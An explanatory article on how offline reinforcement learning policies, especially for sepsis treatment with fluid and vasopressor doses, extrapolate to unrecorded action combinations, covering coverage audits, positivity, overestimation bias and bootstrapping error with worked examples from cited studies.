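# How offline reinforcement learning policies extrapolate to unobserved action combinations, and when that becomes dangerous

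## Policies learned from records, with actions made of several parts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for a rule for making sequences of decisions. A rule is judged by the total reward it collects over time, much of which may arrive long after the decisions that earned it. Usually the program learns by trying actions and observing the results. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to find the best rule it can from a fixed set of records of decisions made by others, mostly human experts. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives medicine as a case where this may be the only workable approach, since nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients. Most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline for that reason, according to Zhao (2026) in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement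 Learning in Healthcare*.

In medicine, robotics and many other fields, one decision often has several parts. For example, a doctor chooses the doses of two drugs and whether to put the patient on a ventilator. The records contain only some of the possible combinations. A policy learned from them can still choose a missing combination, and we cannot tell from the records alone whether that combination would help or harm the patient.

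### One patient in intensive care

Besides treating the infection, doctors caring for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail, support the circulation with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors have no agreed answer on how much of each to give, and trials offer limited help. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reports that 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials. Hospital databases, however, hold the treatment histories of thousands of patients with sepsis. Fifteen of the 21 studies in that review used versions of MIMIC, a public database from Boston.

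Researchers cut the patient's stay into four-hour windows. The *state* summarizes the patient's condition in one window. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used a list of 48 numbers, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (Drudi, Mollura and colleagues, 2024) used a coarser summary, following an earlier sepsis system, the AI Clinician. It sorted all patients into 750 groups and treated each group as one state.

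The *action* is the treatment the doctors gave during the window. The *reward* is a score the designer assigns to what followed. Raghu and colleagues gave +15 if the patient survived the stay and −15 if not, with smaller rewards and penalties during the stay for changes in organ failure and blood lactate. Drudi and colleagues scored only survival at 90 days, giving +100 if the patient was alive and −100 if not.

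A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) uses a discount factor of 0.99 per window and a reward of 100 for survival to 48 hours. A survival reward twelve windows ahead then counts for 100 × 0.99¹², or about 89.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol that can use more detail about each patient. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the records, here the combined habits of the doctors on the ward. Nobody wrote it down, so anyone who needs it has to estimate it from the records.

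The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), gives the total discounted reward to expect if the patient is in state s, the doctors take action a now, and a given policy makes all later decisions. Raghu and colleagues computed the value of every action in the patient's current state and chose the action with the highest value. Because this procedure compares all the actions, a single badly wrong value can determine the choice.

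### Learning values when nothing new can be tried

Q-learning is a common way to estimate these values. It works through the records one step at a time. Each step holds four items: the state s, the action a that the doctors took, the reward r that followed, and the state s′ of the patient four hours later. In the notation of Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, with the maximum written out, the update is

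Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. The new estimate, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the old estimate is 40, the window brought no reward, and the best action in the next state has a value of 60. With γ = 0.99, the new estimate is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. With α = 0.1, the old estimate rises from 40 to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 59.4 = 41.94. Over many passes through the records, these updates carry the effect of the reward at the end of a stay back, window by window, to the value estimates for the first decisions.

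All four items in a step come from the records, but the maximum is taken over every possible action, including those that no doctor took in a state like s′. If the 60 belongs to one of these actions, an unsupported number has raised the value of a treatment that the doctors actually gave. *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2026) describes such values as extrapolated "without evidence".

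A program that can act can correct this mistake by trying the overrated action, getting a worse result than it predicted, and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues, who named the mistake *extrapolation error*, point out that a program learning from a fixed set of records cannot correct itself this way.

Copying the doctors exactly would be safe, but there would then be little reason to learn a policy. Levine and colleagues point out that a policy has to differ somewhere from the recorded decisions to do better than them. Offline learning therefore always involves estimating what would have happened under courses of action that the people in the records did not follow.

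### Sub-actions and combinations

A *sub-action* is one part of an action, such as the dose of one drug. A *combination*, also called a joint or atomic action, is a full action, with one choice for each sub-action. The set of all combinations is the product A₁ × A₂ × … × A_D, where D is the number of sub-actions and A_d is the set of choices for sub-action d.

The standard sepsis task has two sub-actions, vasopressor dose and intravenous fluid dose, with five levels each. Level 0 means that the patient received none in that time window, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the nonzero doses that doctors gave, from lowest to highest. This makes 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. Raghu and colleagues used this grid in 2017, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still uses 25 joint actions of this kind. Both use 48 clinical variables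 for the state.

Level 4 of the grid has no upper limit, so a high dose and an extreme one count as the same action. The grid also omits antibiotics and other treatments the patients received.

Even with only 25 combinations, the records cover some better than others. Twenty of the 25 include some vasopressor, and Raghu and colleagues observed that doctors seldom prescribe it except to the very sickest patients. The records therefore contain few examples of most combinations for patients with milder sepsis.

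A combination can also be common in the database as a whole but missing for patients like the one being treated. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that a standard algorithm trained on the sepsis task tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with severe organ failure. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many of them die anyway. The data included no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm had no evidence against leaving them untreated.

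The *support* of the behaviour policy in a given state is the set of combinations that the doctors choose there with a probability above zero. A combination outside the support never appears in the records for that state, and a rare one inside it may also be missing if the database is small.

Each added sub-action multiplies the number of possible combinations. Three treatments that a doctor either gives or withholds make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and twenty make 1,048,576. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which the action was a daily set of medications drawn from 180 drug categories. If every subset counts as a possible action, there are more than 10⁵⁴ actions, and any database could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

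### Two ways to represent an action

Most recent systems estimate the Q-function with a neural network that maps the state to values. The designer must choose what those values represent.

In a *flat representation*, each combination has a separate output. Tang and colleagues give the example of three binary treatments, for which the network needs 8 outputs. "Antibiotics with ventilation" and "antibiotics alone" are then separate actions, and nothing in the output layer indicates that both include antibiotics.

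An *additive decomposition* gives outputs to the sub-actions instead, and adds them up:

Q(s, a) = q₁(s, a₁) + q₂(s, a₂) + … + q_D(s, a_D)

Each term depends on the patient's whole state but on only one sub-action. Three binary treatments need 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 outputs, one for giving and one for withholding each treatment. The program values a combination by adding the corresponding output for each treatment. A separate output for every combination would require 8, so the difference is small here, but it grows quickly as treatments are added.

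| Action space | Outputs, flat | Outputs, additive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 binary treatments | 8 | 6 |
| Fluid and vasopressor, 5 levels each | 25 | 10 |
| 10 binary treatments | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 binary treatments | 1,048,576 | 40 |

The additive model has even fewer independent numbers than these counts, because raising both outputs for ventilation by 1 and lowering both outputs for antibiotics by 1 leaves every total unchanged. Tang and colleagues therefore count the independent numbers per state as the total number of choices across sub-actions, minus the number of sub-actions, plus one. For three binary treatments, this gives 4, compared with 8 in the flat model.

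The additive model has fewer numbers to estimate, so it needs less data, and a record of one combination also changes the estimated values of all the others that share a part with it. But the model has no term for an *interaction*, the difference between a combination's effect and the sum of its sub-actions' separate effects. Whether that omission matters depends on how the treatments work together in the body.

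### Two drugs and one missing combination

The smallest case that shows the difficulty is a doctor who can give or withhold each of two drugs, A and B. There are four combinations: neither drug, A alone, B alone, and both. Suppose the records contain many patients for each of the first three combinations but none who received both drugs.

| | B withheld | B given |
|---|---|---|
| **A withheld** | on record | on record |
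| **A given** | on record | no record |

A check of one drug at a time would miss the problem, because the records show many patients with and without A, and many with and without B, but none with both. The same problem arises with teams of cooperating programs, where a joint action combines the actions of all the members. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026) describes a gap in combinatorial coverage, in which a dataset of fixed size covers an exponentially smaller share of the joint actions as the team grows, even when it represents each member's own actions well.

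The table above doesn't show why nobody received both drugs. Doctors may know that the pair is dangerous, they may have seen no need for a second drug once the first had worked, or the hospital may have been too small for the case to come up. These explanations call for quite different conclusions.

A program that learns from these records still has to assign a value to giving both drugs, because the maximum in the update runs over all four combinations. If the program stores its values in a table, the entry for both drugs keeps its initial value. In a flat network, the value is whatever training on the other three combinations left at the fourth output. An additive network adds its output for "A given" to its output for "B given". It learned each of those outputs from real patients, none of whom received both drugs.

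If this value is the highest of the four, the policy will prescribe both drugs. That recommendation depends on the model's assumption about starting values or about how effects add up, and the patient records cannot confirm or refute that assumption.

The combination may still be the best of the four. Knowledge of parts sometimes carries over to a new whole, and Levine and colleagues count this among the attractions of offline learning. In their example, a cooking robot with experience of one soup made with onions and meat and another made with carrots and cucumbers could probably learn to make a soup with onions and carrots. But Landers, Killian and colleagues (2024) note in *BraVE*, a paper on a method for large sets of combinations, that treatments that help individually can be harmful together.

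Tang and colleagues tested a case where extrapolation could help, using a simulator of sepsis patients with three binary treatments: antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. In one setting, the simulated doctors never chose the best combination for the patient's state, so a learner could find it only by extrapolating beyond the records. The flat model did rather poorly there, even with a large amount of data. The additive model did better, although its assumption did not quite hold because antibiotics and vasopressors both affect blood pressure in this simulator. A rule that barred every unobserved combination would have excluded the best treatment every time. Tang and colleagues could compare the learned policies by running them on simulated patients and counting the survivors, which hospital records do not allow.

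## Finding out which combinations the data contain

A policy cannot be tried out on hospital records, but a coverage audit can count the action combinations in them. For each combination that the policy might recommend, the audit checks whether every sub-action appears in the records, whether the whole combination appears anywhere, and whether it appears for patients in a similar state.

The check on similar patients matters most, because Q(s, a) is the value of an action in one state. Gottesman and colleagues saw an algorithm recommend minimal treatment for severe organ failure, and that recommendation would fail only this check.

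Causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, has a name for this requirement: *positivity*, or *overlap*. Write π_b(a | s) for the probability that the doctors choose combination a in state s, and π(a | s) for the same probability under the new policy. Positivity then requires that

π_b(a | s) > 0 wherever π(a | s) > 0

The new policy must stay within the support of the behaviour policy, including in the states that its own choices would lead to later in the stay. Textbooks often state a stricter condition, that every treatment has a positive probability in every state, but no good hospital would meet it. An auditor also has only counts from which to estimate the probabilities involved.

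### From single drugs to similar patients

In the sepsis grid, almost any dataset will pass the check on single drugs, because the quartile levels divide the nonzero doses equally, however rare the drug is. In *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a newer cohort of 35,239 patients, almost 6,000 (16.9%) received a vasopressor, which is enough to fill all four levels.

Whole combinations run out of records much sooner. *The Health Gym* (Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues, 2022) uses the records of 8,916 people with HIV who took one of the 50 most common drug combinations. It describes each combination by five choices, with 6, 4, 4, 6 and 2 options, which allow 1,152 combinations. At least 1,102 of these have no record. Some of the gaps exist because the researchers excluded rarer combinations that doctors did prescribe, so an auditor should also count combinations in the raw records.

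Gaps on this scale can make a policy unstable. Kuo and colleagues trained one policy on the real HIV records and another on a synthetic copy that closely matched them. The first policy chose one drug pairing 16.90% of the time, and the second chose it 0.02%. The researchers think the sparse coverage likely caused the difference.

Combinations go missing even when nobody avoids them. Suppose a hospital has records of 20,000 decisions about ten drugs, and doctors give each drug in 10% of decisions, independently of the others. Each drug then has about 2,000 records. For a combination of exactly k particular drugs and no others, the expected number of records is

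20,000 × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| Drugs in the combination | Possible combinations | Expected records of each | Combinations likely to appear at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 775 | 10 |
| 2 | 45 | 86 | 45 |
| 3 | 120 | 9.6 | 120 |
| 4 | 210 | 1.1 | 137 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.12 | 28 |

Altogether, about 344 of the 1,024 possible combinations would appear. If the hospital sorts its patients into 750 states, as the AI Clinician did, and each state comes up equally often, there are about 27 decisions per state. The expected number of records of a particular three-drug combination in a given state then falls to 0.013.

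Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found that real records are similarly sparse. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and counted how often doctors had chosen the treatment it recommends. In one state, which appeared 632 times in the training data, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor (161 times). The learned policy recommended 848 ml of fluid with a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen 6 times.

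Many other states were like that one. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, Ji and colleagues found an average of 6.4 records of that action per state, compared with 154.5 for the doctors' most common action. These states made up 26.2% of the training data.

The AI Clinician's developers described it as limited to decisions that doctors make relatively often. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they took it 5% of the time or less. The filter for rare actions was weak. According to Ji and colleagues, it removed an action from a state only if the data held fewer than five examples of it there.

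### What a handful of records can establish

All six patients who received the rare treatment survived. Of the 161 who received the usual one, 13 died, or about 8%. A model that compares these averages will rank the rare treatment higher. But if the rare treatment had the same death rate as the usual one, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time, since (148/161)⁶ ≈ 0.60.

If n patients received a treatment and none died, the *rule of three* puts the highest death rate compatible with the records, at 95% confidence, at about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the death rate p, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For example, if forty patients received the treatment and none died, the records are compatible with a death rate of up to about 7.5%. The approximation is too crude when n is very small. For six patients it gives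 50%, while the exact solution is 39%.

The rule assumes that the n outcomes are independent. Sepsis patients have about 13 four-hour windows each, so 40 windows with a given combination could come from as few as three or four patients, each with a single outcome. An audit should count patients as well as windows.

### Deciding which patients are similar

With more than 40 measurements per patient, hardly any two states are identical, so the auditor needs a rule for which states to count together.

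When states are clustered, as in the AI Clinician, the auditor counts combinations within each cluster. The counts are easy to read, but they depend on where the cluster boundaries fall. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy using 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. When they used 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. It makes sense to repeat the count under several clusterings and to distrust any combination whose count changes much.

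A cluster can also mix patients whom a doctor would distinguish. One patient in the state that Ji and colleagues examined was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, but the model had no information about the operation. If the six patients in that state who received the rare treatment had some other problem, then no patient like her in that state received it.

Another approach is to find the k records most similar to each patient's, called the nearest neighbours, and calculate the share with each combination. Tang and colleagues estimated the behaviour policy this way. This method avoids fixed borders, but the search always returns k neighbours, even for a patient unlike anyone in the database, so the auditor needs to see the distances too. Rare choices are also easy to miss. If doctors use a combination in 0.5% of similar cases, a search for 100 neighbours will find no example about 61%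 of the time.

The third option is to fit a model that predicts the doctors' choice from the patient's state. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used logistic regression for this in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*. Such a model gives a probability for every combination in every state, which is convenient for the filters discussed later under restricting the policy. But the probability is almost never exactly zero. A combination that no similar patient received might get 0.3%, which is itself an extrapolation.

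A recent system has the same weakness. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors and let the policy choose only among treatments the model proposed. They caution that this restriction does not guarantee that the records cover every treatment the policy selects. Auditors should report the raw counts alongside the probabilities from any model they use.

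### Chance gaps and deliberate gaps

In the ten-drug hospital, about 224 of the 252 five-drug combinations never appear, although no doctor avoided them. A larger database would fill some of these *chance gaps*. More data from the same doctors would not fill a *deliberate gap*, which arises when doctors know of a combination and choose not to use it.

Comparing the count with the number expected by chance helps to tell whether a combination is missing by chance or for another reason. If the expected number is 0.12, finding no records is unremarkable. If it is 86, as for a two-drug combination in the example, something other than chance must explain the absence. The dividing line is around three, because an event expected three times fails to occur with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. Doctors do not choose drugs independently, since many drugs treat the same illness, so the expected number should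 come from similar patients where there are enough of them.

Even a clear shortfall does not prove that a combination is dangerous. Some combinations are unnecessary. Kuo and colleagues note, for example, that HIV drugs from one class can replace drugs from another. Other combinations are rare out of habit. In the diabetes records that Nambiar and colleagues studied, doctors left the treatment unchanged in 51.2% of visits where the patient's long-term blood sugar was above target. The researchers suggest that short consultations or a lack of expertise could explain this. If they are right, some of the rarer treatments would have been better, and a policy that never departs from common practice would repeat the doctors' mistake.

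When doctors avoid a combination because it is dangerous, its absence from the records is a warning. Their reasons may come from trials, physiology or past accidents, none of which appears in the data as a low reward. The more reliably doctors avoid a harmful combination, the fewer records there are of the harm. A learning program that receives only states, actions and rewards cannot distinguish such a gap from one that arose by chance, though someone who knows the drugs often can.

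When doctors deliberately avoid a combination, a few records of its use don't fill the gap, because the patients who received it were unusual. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, meaning that the condition that led the doctor to choose a treatment also affects the outcome. Suppose doctors reserve a pair of drugs for patients for whom every other treatment has failed, and half of them die. The pair will look lethal even if it saved the other half. If doctors instead give the pair only to patients strong enough to tolerate it, it will look safer than it is.

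The second kind of bias has appeared in sepsis research. In one analysis, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate used only patients who had received neither treatment, and these were the healthiest. Adjusting for severity helps if the records contain everything the doctors were reacting to, but Gottesman and colleagues point out that we cannot confirm this with statistics alone.

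Consistent treatment can cause difficulties even when no cell is empty. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tried to predict changes in the severity of sepsis. Adding the doctors' actions to the model did not significantly improve its predictions. They suggest that the doctors' choices may have varied too little to have a measurable effect. The result is preliminary, and unrecorded differences between patients could also mask an effect.

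### How often each sepsis combination occurs

Counts for the 25 sepsis combinations are very uneven. In the records used by Drudi and colleagues, doctors gave neither treatment about 25% of the time and no vasopressor about 85% of the time. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Treatment in the window | Combinations | Share of decisions | Average per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 25% | 25% |
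| Fluid only | 4 | 60% | 15% |
| Vasopressor, with or without fluid | 20 | 15% | 0.75% |

Nambiar and colleagues report a similar figure for the most common combination, the lowest level of both treatments, which accounted for 27.1% of decisions in 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They put the least common at 1.9%, which is probably a mistake. One of their procedures resamples the data until all 25 combinations have an equal share of 4%, and it multiplies the rarest by 23.69, so the original share must have been about 4% / 23.69, or 0.17%. The same calculation on their diabetes data gives 0.01% for the rarest treatment, which matches the figure they report.

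In a training set the size of Pei and colleagues' (39,425 steps), 0.17% would be 67 records, spread over patients in every condition. The range of patient states these records cover matters as well as their number. Tang and colleagues found that combinations with high fluid doses had fewer records than those with low doses, and that the high-dose records came from more varied patient states.

Adding treatments to the grid leaves less data for each combination. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* adds sedation and ventilation, which makes 100 combinations for 18,200 patients. With 13 windows per patient, each combination has about 2,370 decisions on average, but if the distribution is like the one above, the average is a poor guide to how many the rare combinations have.

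Nambiar and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by resampling, drawing records of rare combinations repeatedly and records of common ones less often. They were concerned that a cautious learning method, which lowers the values of poorly supported actions, would otherwise mostly repeat the most common treatment. With full resampling, the diabetes policy's agreement with the doctors fell from 62.5% to 41.3%. Resampling makes a policy more likely to choose rare treatments, but it adds no patients. If 67 records become almost 1,600, the evidence still comes from the original 67, including any peculiarities of those patients, so an audit has to use the counts from before resampling.

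The AI Clinician instead deleted actions with fewer than five records in a given state. If that ruled out every action, the policy gave no treatment, even though that action also had fewer than five records.

Merging combinations is another option. For a second hospital with 571 patients, Pei and colleagues evaluated their policy on the five vasopressor levels alone, ignoring fluid dose. Each level then has more records, but the counts no longer show whether patients received the vasopressor with little fluid or a lot.

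### The table to ask for

A gap in the data does harm only if the policy recommends a combination in it, so the audit has to compare the policy's choices with the doctors'. In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that doctors gave vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor, in 38.8% of decisions. Several of the learned policies recommended it in more than 90%, and two recommended it every time. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* shows that doctors mostly used low vasopressor doses, while an unconstrained policy chose higher ones.

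An auditor should ask for a table with one row per recommended combination, split by type of patient where the policy treats types differently, and should start with the combinations whose use would increase most. The figures below are invented for a hospital like the one with ten drugs. The expected counts assume that drugs are chosen independently, and the limit on the death rate comes from the rule of three.

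| Recommended combination | Records of its rarest drug | Records of the combination (expected) | Share of decisions, doctors → policy | Similar patients who received it | Deaths among them (highest compatible rate) | Clinician's view of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1,950 | 90 (86) | 0.45% → 3% | 40 | 0 (7.5%) | No gap, but few patients |
| C + D + E | 1,980 | 9 (10) | 0.045% → 1% | 0 | No data | Probably chance |
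| F + G | 2,010 | 0 (86) | 0% → 2% | 0 | No data | Deliberate: known harmful interaction |
| A + C + E + H + J | 1,950 | 0 (0.1) | 0% → 0.5% | 0 | No data | Unknown: too rare to judge from counts |

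## Why value estimates go wrong for unobserved combinations

If an audit finds no records of a combination that the policy recommends, the model extrapolated that combination's high estimated value. Q-learning tends to overestimate such values, and the error then spreads to its estimates for treatments that doctors gave many times.

### A value for every combination

In the flat sepsis model, each record moves one of the network's 25 outputs, the one for the combination the doctors gave, toward its target. The other 24 shift too because they share its inner layers, but that record does not pull them toward their true values.

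A better algorithm cannot fill this gap. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs pairs of decision problems that differ only in the final rewards of two actions, neither of which appears in the data. The two problems in each pair produce identical data, so no algorithm can tell which one produced it.

Fujimoto and colleagues list three causes of extrapolation error. One is a lack of records. Another is having only a few records of an action whose results vary, as with the six sepsis patients who all survived after receiving a rare treatment. The third is that training fits the network most closely to the doctors' common choices, while the new policy may make different ones.

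The policy can fail even when its value estimates are correct for every combination of state and action in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues show this with two states and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and nothing else earns a reward. The data contain only the best behaviour, which is to take action 1 in the first state and then action 0 in the second, which leads back to the first. The learning method estimates an action's value from records of the same action in other states. Each action is recorded in only one state, so it gets the same value in both. With γ = 0.9, these values are 5.26 for action 1 and 4.74 for action 0, and each is correct for the state where the action was recorded. Because action 1 has the higher value, the policy also takes it in the second state, where it earns nothing. In a coverage audit, both actions would appear in the data, but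 not for similar patients.

### How the maximum selects the overestimates

In one state s′ of the earlier example with drugs A and B, the true values are 55 for neither drug, 70 for A alone, 65 for B alone and 60 for both. The network has learned the first three correctly but has no data on giving both drugs. Its estimate for the pair is off by 25 points and is equally likely to be too high or too low.

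If the estimate is too low, at 35, the maximum over the four combinations is still 70 and the error has no effect. If it is too high, at 85, the maximum becomes 85 and the policy gives both drugs, which leaves the patient 10 points worse off than A alone. The average of the two maxima is 77.5, which is 7.5 points above the value of the best treatment, even though the estimate for the pair was right on average.

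Errors of any origin can have this effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves this for the case where all actions are equally good. Unobserved combinations are especially prone to it because their errors are larger. *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (Beeson, Ireland and Montana, 2024) models the maximum as the highest draw from two pools, one with small errors for actions in the data and one with large errors for the rest.

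Suppose eight combinations are equally good. Seven have records, and their value estimates have a typical error of 1 point. The eighth has no records, and its estimate has a typical error of 5 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the unobserved combination gets the highest estimate about 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all eight estimates had the same typical error. When it ranks first, its estimate is about 5 points too high on average.

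### How large the inflation can get

A toy model shows how the error builds up over repeated updates. Suppose that in every state K combinations are equally good, and that the errors in their estimated values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let m(K) be the expected maximum of the K errors. Each update takes the maximum, adds m(K) to whatever inflation B the values already have, and multiplies the total by the discount factor:

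B ← γ · (B + m(K))

For K = 8 and γ = 0.9, the inflation is 1.3 error units after one update, 2.4 after two and 8.3 after ten. It levels off at B = γ · m(K) / (1 − γ), or about 13 error units.

| Equally good combinations | Expected maximum error, m(K) | Inflation after many updates (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | 29 |

A hospital stay ends, so the inflation there can grow over only a limited number of steps. With 25 combinations, 13 windows and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value of the first decision would be too high by about 22 times the typical error. If the typical error is 5 points and the reward for survival is 100, the estimate would be 110 points too high, which is more than the entire reward. Some of these errors are easy to detect. If the only reward is 100 for survival at the end, no true value can exceed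 100, so any estimate above that is certainly wrong, although an estimate below 100 may still be wrong.

The toy model makes several assumptions that a real network will break:

- **Equal values.** Overestimation is greatest when all the combinations are equally good. If one is better than the others by many error units, no error is large enough to change the order, and the maximum is nearly correct.
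- **Fresh errors.** The model draws new errors at every update. A real network's errors persist from one update to the next, so the same combination can stay overrated throughout training.
- **Independence.** If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected maximum shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 13 units to 9, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces them to 4. Outputs that share inner layers probably do have correlated errors.
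- **Normal errors.** If the errors are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expected maximum is (K − 1)/(K + 1), a formula that van Hasselt and colleagues also derive. This is 0.78 for 8 combinations and can never exceed 1, however many there are. The growth with K in the table comes from rare large errors.

Correlation between the errors does not remove the problem altogether, because the proof by van Hasselt and colleagues does not require independent errors. If the K errors sum to zero and their mean square is C, the largest is at least √(C / (K − 1)), which is 0.38 for eight combinations and C = 1. The figure of 13 units is not a forecast for a particular network, but some upward bias is hard to avoid.

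### How the error reaches well-recorded treatments

In the two-drug example, the network estimated the value of giving both drugs in state s′ at 85, but the best treatment there was worth only 70. Suppose a record from four hours earlier shows that the doctors gave a common treatment and the patient then moved to s′. With γ = 0.99, the target for that treatment is 0.99 × 85 = 84.15, when it should be 69.3. Even if doctors gave this treatment a thousand times, every record that leads to s′ has the same inflated target, so more such records would only fit the network more closely to the wrong value.

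Using one estimate to calculate another in this way is known as *bootstrapping*. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how the error travels with an inequality. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error in a value after round k of updates, and δₖ(s, a) the error that the network adds in that round by failing to match its target. Then

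ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

The last term is the largest expected error among all actions in the next state, including actions with no records. With γ = 0.99, this error shrinks by only 1% with each step back to an earlier decision. An error of 15 points in the last of 13 windows can therefore add about 13 points to the estimated value of the first decision.

The inflation can change the policy because it is uneven. It is greatest for treatments that lead to states where coverage is poor. Suppose treatment A usually leads to a condition that doctors manage in many ways, and treatment B to one they always manage the same way. The condition after B has more unobserved combinations, so B may look better only because less is known about what follows it.

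Even programs that can try out their actions overestimate how well those actions will turn out. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied DQN, a Q-learning program with a neural network, as it learned to play Atari video games. Its value estimates were well above the scores it later earned, and in two games where the excess was extreme, its results fell when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double Q-learning, uses one set of values to choose the best action and a second set to evaluate it, so that an error that makes an action look best does not also inflate its estimated value. The version they built for neural networks keeps the two sets only partly separate, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it as a partial remedy. Offline learning adds another difficulty because both sets of values come from the same records. If nobody received both drugs, the records contain no evidence about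 the pair, and the two sets may well share the same error.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions in which a second network learns to produce the action with the highest estimated value. The learner never moved the robot itself. It received one of three sets of data, each covering a million time steps:

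| Data | Where they came from | Result for the offline learner |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything another DDPG program did while learning, with a lot of random variation added to its actions | Poor performance, highly unstable values |
| Concurrent | The steps of another DDPG program, which both programs learned from at the same time | Worse than the other program in every trial |
| Imitation | A trained expert | Soon left the expert's actions, values diverged, failed to learn |

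The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both programs used the same algorithm and the same data, and differed mainly in that only one could act on its estimates and observe the results. That program's value estimates stayed stable, while the offline learner's diverged.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether more data would help by training a similar algorithm on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The learned policy earned negative total rewards, but its estimated values were positive and enormous. Adding more expert data did not correct this mismatch.

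They then compared datasets of a million steps each from random, mediocre and near-optimal policies. An ordinary algorithm with no protection against extrapolation often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data. They attribute this to the random policy taking every action with equal probability, which leaves no action outside the data. An expert policy avoids bad actions, so the learner has no evidence that those actions are bad. Hospital records resemble the expert data in this respect.

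Random behaviour has a different weakness in that it seldom reaches the states that matter. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG could learn from just 5,000 random steps, but only in two small tasks: swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm.

Theory also suggests that errors can be larger for rarely chosen actions. *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning* (Xi, Tang and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper bound on extrapolation error in which an action's own contribution is proportional to 1/√π_b(a | s), where π_b(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes it. An action that doctors choose 0.25% of the time contributes ten times as much as one they choose 25% of the time, and for an action they never choose, the bound is infinite. The actual error may be smaller than the bound.

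All these experiments used simulators, where the researchers could run the learned policy and discover that its value estimates were wrong. The robots' actions were continuous forces at several joints, which matters for the newer work on extrapolation.

### When networks extrapolate acceptably

A network can estimate the value of some unseen actions well. Suppose the records contain forces of 0.2 and 0.6 at a robot's joint. A force of 0.4 lies between them, so if the effect of force changes smoothly, the network will probably estimate its value quite well. The records provide much less information about a force of 0.9, which lies outside that range.

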